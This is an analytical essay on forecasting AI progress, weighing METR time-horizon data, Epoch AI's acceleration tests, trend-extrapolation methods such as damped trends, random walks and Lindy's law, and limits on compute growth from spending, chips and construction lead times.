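Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the fits minimised different losses and they had no later data to predict. In the last row, the two-part model with exponential links has an error eight times larger than that of METR's plain exponential, even though it turns into that exponential when γ₂ is close to zero and so ought to fit at least as well. The ranking therefore depends on the loss each fit minimised as well as on the shape of the curve.

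In the version with sigmoid links, the base part had its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning part would reach its inflection in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate, and finally stops growing. This explains how a series of technologies could look exponential for a while. But each factor's growth rate only falls, so the product's growth rate can only fall too. The theorem therefore can't account for growth that sped up after 2024, although the fitted model can, because it switches reasoning on partway through.

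The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract makes the same case and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The stated aim is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast in their place.

### What METR measured next

But the single sigmoid implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR's estimates on the original tasks were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so a curve that fits them passes through roughly 100 minutes in June. That is the curve's inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. In December 2025, two months before the preprint, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models.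 The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that estimate alone did not rule out the ceiling. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it later put at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling.

METR was changing its methods over the same months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows.

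| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row combines their old estimates with the new ones. In both columns, growth looks faster the later the series starts. The columns also differ, mainly because the tasks changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A forecaster who combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for recent ones could therefore create a change in slope caused only by the difference between the tests.

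Errors in the task lengths may have a similar effect. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models and makes growth appear to accelerate. Correcting for this might lower recent horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

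A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to flatten to fit them. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on them.

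All these problems matter much more to an estimate of curvature, which depends heavily on the newest points, than to the 200-minute ceiling. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours, still above the ceiling.

METR attached its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, so few were hard enough to show where such a model starts to fail. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and growth remained exponential for some abilities. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human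 Work*, relays a report that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If those second-hand figures are right, the levelling-off that the two-part model projected for the second half of 2026 had not appeared by November. But few AI models had come out since July, and the tasks had changed again. AI models also did worse where judgement mattered. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

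That one sigmoid failed does not show that growth is exactly exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results from METR's enlarged task set: a line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. The line and the quadratic reach a 125-year horizon two and a half years apart. The power law allowed for either acceleration or a slowdown, and its estimate leaned towards acceleration, with no support for a slowdown. Moss also warns that all these forecasts are too confident, because they treat METR's task lengths as exact.

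### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the opposite claim, that progress has sped up, by withholding later data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

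Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second was a line with a break wherever the data supported one, and the third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five bent upwards at different speeds, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI did not let these five bend downwards, and it included no sigmoid. The study could therefore distinguish acceleration from steady growth, but only the second and third curves could have revealed a slowdown.

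For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to an early stretch of data, predicted later values, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before running the comparison, it chose prediction error over the next six months as its main criterion. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check how robust each result was, it removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and looked at whether a different curve then performed best. It counted any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate guide, not a formal test.

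The separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine the new rate precisely.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in slope reliably.

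This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but it has two weaknesses. First, Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had arrived and that progress seemed to have sped up around then, so hindsight shaped the winning curve even though later data tested it. Second, the three measures that agree all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the result. Their agreement is therefore closer to a single finding about checkable tasks than to three separate findings about AI.

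The slope may have changed again in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic. On the company's own index of test results, progress since that month was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But it cautioned that the earlier rate might have been unusually low.

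Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single upward step at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. He had always been sceptical of that reading and argues that the unreleased models rule it out. The distinction matters because only a steeper slope would keep widening the gap over the old trend. Outsiders can't check which happened because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

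Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Five months is much too short to establish a change of slope, but the comparison suggests that a growth rate measured on checkable tasks may not hold for ordinary research.

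### Whether the choice of scale creates the curve

Even with perfect data, whether AI capability is accelerating depends on the scale used, and we can't tell from the measurements which scale is right. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because each gain is larger than the last, but steady if measured in doublings. If each further doubling represents a smaller gain in real ability, progress is slowing.

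In symbols, let y be the logarithm of the horizon and let g(y) be some other scale that ranks models in the same order. The second derivative of g(y) over time is

g′(y) × y″ + g″(y) × (y′)².

The first term has the same sign as the curvature of y. The second depends on how the new scale stretches or squeezes the old one, and it can be large when progress is fast. So two people can accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree about the sign of the curvature. The ECI has the same weakness, because the size of its steps depends partly on the statistical model that converts test scores into points.

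METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Both of their statistical models predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than a refined version of METR's method did, on all 12 measures they used.

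The best models crossed most of this flat stretch in 2024, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration. If it explained all of it, growth should have slowed once models had left the stretch, but METR's estimates on the enlarged set suggest that it did not. The horizon doubled about every 117 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at 60 minutes. It then doubled about every 113 days to reach 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, even though each doubling took more ability than on the flat stretch. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it compares only three models, each with wide error bars.

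Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. On this scale, equal increases in ability multiply a model's odds of success on a task by the same factor. Using the logarithm of the horizon is therefore more than a convention, at least for these software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

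Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. Opus 4.6's time horizon is above the ceiling of the 200-minute sigmoid whether the chart shows minutes, doublings or something else, so it contradicts that curve on all of them. The date when a model first passes a given threshold also stays the same, so forecasters can still test predictions about when the time horizon will reach a week or a month.

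Researchers can also check whether a particular bend comes from the scale. If it does, developers who are behind should show the same bend later, when their models reach the same score. If AI progress itself sped up, those developers should show the bend at about the same date, but at a lower score.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to computing power. Operations, dollars and watts have a true zero and equal units, so once everyone agrees on what to count, a fall in their growth rate reflects a change in the quantity itself. The problem returns when a forecaster translates slower compute growth into slower AI progress. The safest approach is then to name one measure of capability and use it throughout.

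## Projecting a growth rate that is changing

Ten or so data points seldom show how a growth rate is changing, so a projection depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses. Suppose a measure of computing power has grown 4× a year on average over the past twenty years, but only 3× a year over the past ten. The table sets its present level at 1 and projects it in six ways, where h is the number of years ahead.

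| Projection | Level after h years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, long-run rate | 4^h | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| Constant growth, recent rate | 3^h | 243 | 59,049 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 3^(φ + φ² + … + φ^h) | 57 | 626 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling K = 1,000 | K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × 3^−h) | 196 | 983 |
| Growth rate rising 10% a year | 3^(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1^h) | 1,600 | 231 million |
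| Random walk with drift | 3^h × e^(sum of h yearly shocks) | 80 to 738 | 9,600 to 362,000 |

Every row except the first starts from growth of 3× a year, but their ten-year forecasts range from 626 to 231 million.

### What each curve assumes

Projecting a constant growth rate means assuming that whatever drove growth over the chosen period will continue to drive it. The long-run rate is misleading when an old cause of growth has gone, and the recent rate is misleading when growth in the last few years was unusually slow or fast. The choice between them matters because the difference compounds. After ten years, forecasts based on growth of 4x and 3x a year differ by a factor of 18.

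A damped trend multiplies the logarithmic growth rate by a fixed fraction, φ, each year. With φ at 0.9, the yearly growth factor falls from 3× to 2.69× next year and 1.91× in the fifth year. Total future growth equals φ ÷ (1 − φ) years of growth at the present rate. For φ = 0.9 that is nine years, so the quantity can never pass 3^9, or about 19,700 times its present level. Few people who choose 0.9 will have had that ceiling in mind, and it is very sensitive to φ. A value of 0.8 gives 19-fold growth in five years and a ceiling of 81 times the present level, while 0.95 gives 112-fold growth and a ceiling of about 1.2 billion times. A forecaster who can't tell whether φ is 0.8 or 0.95 can still make a rough five-year forecast but knows almost nothing about the ceiling.

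To use a logistic curve, the forecaster has to specify a ceiling. In the example, growth starts at close to 3× a year and the level reaches half the ceiling after 6.3 years. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays that midpoint by only 2.1 years, so even a rough physical limit can be informative if growth is fast. These forecasts usually fail because the chosen limit applies to only one technology, and another replaces it.

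The damped formula also covers growth that speeds up, if φ is greater than 1. This assumes that progress feeds on itself, and small errors in φ soon become enormous errors in the forecast. A random walk with drift assumes instead that the growth rate has a constant average (the drift) and that each year adds an unpredictable shock:

log level next year = log level this year + drift + shock.

The error bars in the earlier discussion of curvature assumed that each point scatters independently around a fixed line, so that an unusually bad year has no effect on the next. In a random walk the lost ground stays lost, and the forecast starts from the latest level instead of returning to the old line. If shocks have standard deviation s and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after h years is

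s² × (h + h²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from uncertainty about the drift. The ranges in the table assume ten past changes and shocks that typically multiply or divide a year's growth by 1.5. These ranges should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time, but they will be too narrow if the average growth rate changes, because the model assumes it is constant.

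### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

Most of the evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast the withheld final values of many business, economic and demographic series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added damping to a standard method that projects a straight line from the latest level and slope. They ran both versions on the 1,001 series of the first competition, choosing φ for each series from its earlier data. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true value.

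| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping reduced the median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, a smaller gain than in these averages, so it helped mainly by avoiding some very large misses. Most of the series were monthly, and only those were forecast more than eight steps ahead, so the longest horizons in steps are short in calendar time. Yearly forecasts stopped at six years. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and it was about as accurate on yearly data as the linear version. A commercial system that damped every trend made some extremely large errors when the trend continued.

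Damping did better in later competitions. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted their method to the 3,003 series of the third competition, M3, and got an average error of 13.5% or 13.8%, depending on how they set the starting values. The fitted φ was strictly between 0 and 1 in 84% or 70% of all series, and in 71% or 57% of the yearly ones. Gardner's review of the field, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that applying a damped trend to every series was still difficult to beat.

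The 2009 paper also interprets φ as the probability that the current trend survives another period. If growth has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good, the trend has a 59% chance of surviving all five years, in which case the quantity grows the full 243-fold. The damped forecast of 57-fold growth is the probability-weighted geometric mean of all the possible outcomes, including those where growth stops early, so it is a mistake to present it as the single most likely path.

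The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put damping first among their principles. They also proposed a simple method that takes the average growth rate in logarithms, halves it, and adjusts for the latest error. On yearly M3 series up to six years ahead, its average error was 16.1%, against 16.7% for the method that had won M3. But the M3 winner also halves the trend, without first taking logarithms, so the comparison is better evidence for logarithms than for halving. In the running example, halving the logarithmic growth rate would cut the five-year forecast from 243-fold to 16-fold.

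Halving the measured trend would be hard to justify for computing. Castle and colleagues were able to imitate the yearly M4 data using average growth of about 3% a year and ordinary yearly shocks of about 6%. When shocks are twice as large as growth, much of any measured trend is noise, so shrinking it is sensible. In the running example, growth is nearly three times as large as a typical shock on a logarithmic scale. When Castle and colleagues raised average growth in their simulations from 1% to 5% a year and left the shocks unchanged, the halving method's error rose from 13.0% to 16.6%.

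In *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998) found that the best method depends on the kind of data. Damped smoothing beat the Robust Trend method on the original 1,001 competition series, but Robust Trend did best on a more uniform set of telecommunications series. A forecaster of computing power should therefore treat the competition results as a reason to consider damping, and use records of technology to decide how much to apply.

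### Random walks and the cost of technology

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer. They treated each year in the record as the present, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

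The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent, because good years tended to follow good years. The model that best explained the forecasts' accuracy carries 63% of one year's shock over into the next year's change. With that adjustment, the five-year range in the running example widens from 80–738 to about 57–1,030. The damped forecast of 57 is therefore at the lower edge of the range expected with no slowdown. Even a growth rate well below 3× for five years would be weak evidence that the underlying average had fallen.

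Farmer and Lafond also tested how much history to use. Forecast errors shrank as the record lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as they would have if each technology's average rate had stayed constant. By their formula, a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes has half the expected squared error of one based on 5. This favours the long-run rate over the recent one unless the forecaster knows that something has changed. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts.

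There was some sign that progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at long horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Beyond 11 years, there was evidence of a real bias, though from far fewer technologies. This record therefore gives little support for damping as a general rule in forecasts of about a decade or less.

But the sample somewhat favoured constant growth. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. This could exclude a technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose, although a forecaster in the tenth year could not have known they would rise. Of the remaining 53, 39 came from the chemical industry and only four were hardware. None improved as fast as 3× a year; the fastest, DNA sequencing,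 improved about 2.3× a year.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. If that relationship held at 3× a year, shocks would typically multiply or divide a year's growth by about 2.3, and the ranges in the table would be much too narrow. This estimate extrapolates beyond their data and applies a finding about costs to quantities, so it is only a reason to be cautious about confident ranges.

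It may be better to extrapolate from cumulative production than from time. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total number of units produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. If so, a slowdown in production should slow the fall in costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with those from a plain time trend. Wright's law did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction by a similar amount. One reason may be that production has usually grown exponentially too, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about technologies whose production suddenly stops growing, where the two forecasts would differ most.

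### Growth that has sped up over a century

Over longer periods, the rate of improvement in information technology has changed. Nagy and colleagues studied six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, using only the record performance at each date. Doubling times had shortened in all six, and statistical tests rejected a plain exponential.

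To test this, they fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. With the present level set at 1 and the present growth rate at g, it has the form

level after h years = (1 + λgh)^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero and the level becomes infinite. With growth of 3× a year and λ at −0.1, this happens after 9.1 years, so the curve cannot provide a ten-year forecast. Nagy and colleagues estimated dates for these infinities but considered them much too uncertain to be meaningful. A physical quantity must stop following the curve before the level becomes infinite.

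Two other curves fitted about as well: a pair of exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially (fifth row of the table). Nagy and colleagues could not establish which of the three curves was best, although the curves diverge widely when extrapolated. They also warned that the curves were fitted to past data and might not predict anything. The curve with a break is especially unhelpful for forecasting, since a trend that has changed once could change again.

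A century of acceleration is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's results, because a growth rate that rises slowly over a hundred years can look constant over the ten or twenty that a forecaster uses. The long record counts against a strong presumption that growth in computing must slow as the technology gets older. It is much weaker evidence that growth will speed up in the next five years.

### When one technology replaces another

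Computing power has kept growing for so long partly because new technologies replaced old ones. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Each technology roughly followed an S-curve, but plotted together the curves can look like one continuous exponential.

Suppose each new technology eventually performs 81 times better than the one before and a replacement arrives every four years. Overall growth then averages 81^(1/4), or 3× a year, even though every technology levels off. If replacements start to arrive every six years instead, average growth drops to 2.1×. A forecaster who sees the current technology levelling off needs to know how soon its successor will be ready and how much better it will be. Growth in the product of sigmoids that Ge and colleagues analysed can only slow down, but a replacement can restore faster growth because most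 of its improvement is still ahead.

The clock speed of personal-computer processors rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. It levelled off at about 3.5 billion soon afterwards because faster chips produced too much heat. Chip designers then began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, so the total number of operations per second kept rising even though clock speed had almost stopped improving.

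More total operations help only if the task can use them. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must happen in order, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The switch to many cores therefore helped work that divides easily, such as training AI models, more than it helped programs that run one step at a time. New generations of chips also need more expensive factories, whose price has doubled about every four years, so the market has to keep growing to pay for the next one.

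Sometimes a technology levels off and no successor arrives. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the air speed record. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour and stayed there, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. The history of computing makes succession seem more dependable than it is, since people draw charts of successive technologies for fields where succession worked. Levelling off in one component is weak evidence about the whole trend, but past successions don't guarantee another.

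### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander thinks forecasters should model the causes of a trend where possible, as epidemiologists can. His main subject is trends that nobody understands well enough to predict their end. For these he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so he expects it to last about seven more. He puts the chance of its ending within two years at 22%.

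The 22% comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will last at least two more years if its total life is at least nine years, which means that at most 7/9 of its life has passed. The probability of that is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age T has a t ÷ (T + t) chance of ending within t years.

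This gives an even chance of another seven years, but the average remaining life is infinite because the distribution includes a small chance of extremely long lives. The essay states the rule both as an average and as a median, which are different. A Pareto distribution, the family Alexander assumes, has an average remaining life of seven years only if long lives are rarer than they are here. The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

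The start date matters just as much. The table uses calendar years up to 2026.

| Trend, and when it began | Age | Ends within two years, if the median remaining life equals its age | The same, if the average does |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's faster time-horizon growth, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| AI progress since GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% | 33% |
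| Rapid growth in training compute, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 21% |

The fast growth measured since 2024 and the longer growth of deep learning are different trends, so they can have different chances of ending. A forecaster who extends the fast rate should estimate how long it will last from the age of that rate, not the age of deep learning. Using the age of deep learning would be inconsistent, because the forecast would combine the short record's growth rate with the long record's durability.

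The random-moment assumption is also doubtful, because people argue about a trend's end when the trend has become striking or when they can already see a limit ahead. Age also doesn't always predict a longer future. An 80-year-old will almost certainly not live another 80 years, because we know how long people live. Similarly, information about a coming shortage or a planned expansion should override the rule.

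"Ending" here means any change in the trend's shape, including an acceleration, so on Alexander's own assumptions the chance of a slowdown within two years must be somewhat below 22%. Astral Codex Ten uses the rule to put the burden of proof on people who say that AI progress will level off before some worrying point. The rule does count against predicting an imminent end without a reason. But it also gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years, which is a poor basis for extending a straight line that far.

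Lindy's law gives forecasts close to those of a damped trend over the horizons most forecasters care about. Suppose a seven-year-old trend of 3× growth a year continues at that rate until it ends, and growth then stops. If we average the logarithms of the possible outcomes, Lindy's law gives 51-fold growth in five years and 673-fold in ten, while damping of 0.9 gives 57-fold and 626-fold. The forecasts diverge over longer horizons because damping of 0.9 limits total growth to a fixed ceiling, whereas Lindy's law sets no limit.

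Assuming that growth stops completely is harsh, though. If growth only drops to half its old rate when the trend ends, the five-year figure under Lindy's law rises from 51-fold to 111-fold. For a five-year forecast, the growth rate after a break matters much more than the choice between these two rules, and neither rule gives that rate.

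## Forecasting AI computing supply from money, power and chips

Forecasters can estimate how fast computing power will grow after a trend breaks by splitting growth into its causes and asking when each will have to slow. Training compute grows through higher spending and better price-performance, so if spending stops rising, it will grow only as fast as price-performance improves.

### When spending stops rising

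In the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) applied this reasoning to training systems, meaning all the chips a developer can use to train one model. The last two rows of the table extend his trend.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second (16-bit) | Cost | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | – | 2 × 10^25 |
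| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s, for models such as Grok 3 | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Trend continues | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | Trend continues | – | $770 billion | – |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55× a year. At that rate, it would rise about 2,000-fold in six years. The cost grows 2.35× a year, which gives the $140 billion and $770 billion in the last two rows. Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible, but he doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

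Once spending levels off, Nesov expects growth of 1.4× a year from price-performance. That is close to an Epoch AI estimate and to the improvement he calculated from the costs of the 2024 and 2026 systems. Repeating the 2,000-fold gain would then take

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050. The logarithmic growth rate falls by almost three-quarters.

Other estimates of price-performance change the waiting time a lot. The second 2,000-fold gain takes 19 years at the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, and 34 years at 1.25×, the long-run average for Nvidia's data-centre chips excluding one-off gains. The growth rate still falls by at least two-thirds in both cases, so the conclusion that growth would slow sharply is fairly robust. The date of the slowdown is not robust, because it depends on a judgement about how much investors will pay for one system.

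### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter on the essay split the same growth by physical supply:

training compute = operations per second per unit of chip area × area of chips produced × share of those chips used in the run × length of the run.

The commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35×, 1.65× and 1.5× a year for the next few years. Together they give about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's rate. But two of them include gains that must end. AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, so their makers could expand into spare capacity for a while, and no training run can use more than all the chips in the world. Once those gains ended, the commenter expected chip production to grow 1.3× a year and hardware efficiency 1.2×, or 1.56× combined. The second 2,000-fold gain would then take 17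 years instead of 22.

Both methods describe the same chips, so their results should match. The commenter suggested that profit margins explained part of the gap. If demand stopped growing, Nvidia could no longer charge several times what its chips cost to make, and a fixed budget would buy more of them.

Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a complete training system. Removing them all would multiply the computing power per dollar by about 2.5, equal to less than three years of growth at 1.4× a year. If prices fell before 2029, the gain would also come during the period of fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a data centre's cost, and removing it would gain less than one year of growth.

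Most of the remaining difference came from Nesov's assumption that spending would stay flat for two decades. He compared the largest projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that a large technology company could afford 25 years later. A similar rise after 2028, with two years of a company's budget going into one system, would pay for an $840 billion system by 2050. That is six times the cost of the 2028 system, and it would bring the second 2,000-fold gain forward to about 2045. Spending would grow 1.1× a year and price-performance 1.4×, for a total of about 1.55×, almost exactly the commenter's figure. However, Nesov expected spending to crash in the early 2030s and then recover from a lower level.

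The 1.4× figure may depend on spending. Another commenter argued that if chip sales stop growing, chip companies' research budgets will too, and hardware could almost stop improving. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but kept the historical rate as an anchor for lack of a better one. That rate comes from decades when the chip market was growing, so it is weak evidence of how fast hardware would improve if the market stopped growing.

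Nesov's forecast assumes that training models to reason fails to produce general new abilities and that no other breakthrough brings in much more money. He didn't particularly expect that scenario, but couldn't rule it out.

### When building takes longer

In Nesov's calculation, developers can build as fast as they can pay. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that construction times would slow growth before developers ran out of money. They expect investors to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next, because nobody knows what a system a thousand times larger would earn. Larger systems take longer to build, which delays those returns.

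| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

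Edelman and Ho summarise this as one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2× a year, a rate they took from its yearly compute spending. At that rate, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to around 2035.

Edelman and Ho's argument for a delay is clearer than how they arrive at five years. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only about two years. In their projection the delays accumulate, presumably because each step has to wait for the one before. They describe the adjustment without giving a formula. When they consider a weaker effect, they also put their baseline at eight months per tenfold increase, not a year.

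Growth to a trillion dollars by 2035 averages about 1.5× a year. If price-performance also improves 1.4× a year, OpenAI's computing power would still grow about 2.1× a year, well above the 1.55× that Nesov and the commenter settled on. The lead-time argument therefore implies an earlier but milder slowdown than Nesov's.

Edelman and Ho gave several reasons why lead times might slow growth less than they had estimated. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal for a project of that size. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could shorten the work further. Investors might be able to use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Edelman and Ho thought the true effect might be half as large, but that lead times would not shrink enough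 to prevent a slowdown. Their claim also applied only to a company's total stock of computing power, so training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

The argument depends heavily on investors waiting to see what one data centre earns before they order the next. If a company instead orders a bigger data centre every year, it will receive a bigger one every year, however long each takes to build. Deliveries spread out while lead times are lengthening, but that alone does not cause a large slowdown.

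### Whether investors have waited

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. These companies are ordering capacity two or three years ahead, before they know what their present capacity will earn.

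Some of the commitments are less binding than they appear. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that Anthropic and Google can cancel their computing contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Such clauses restore the decision points that Edelman and Ho described for buyers, even if construction has already begun.

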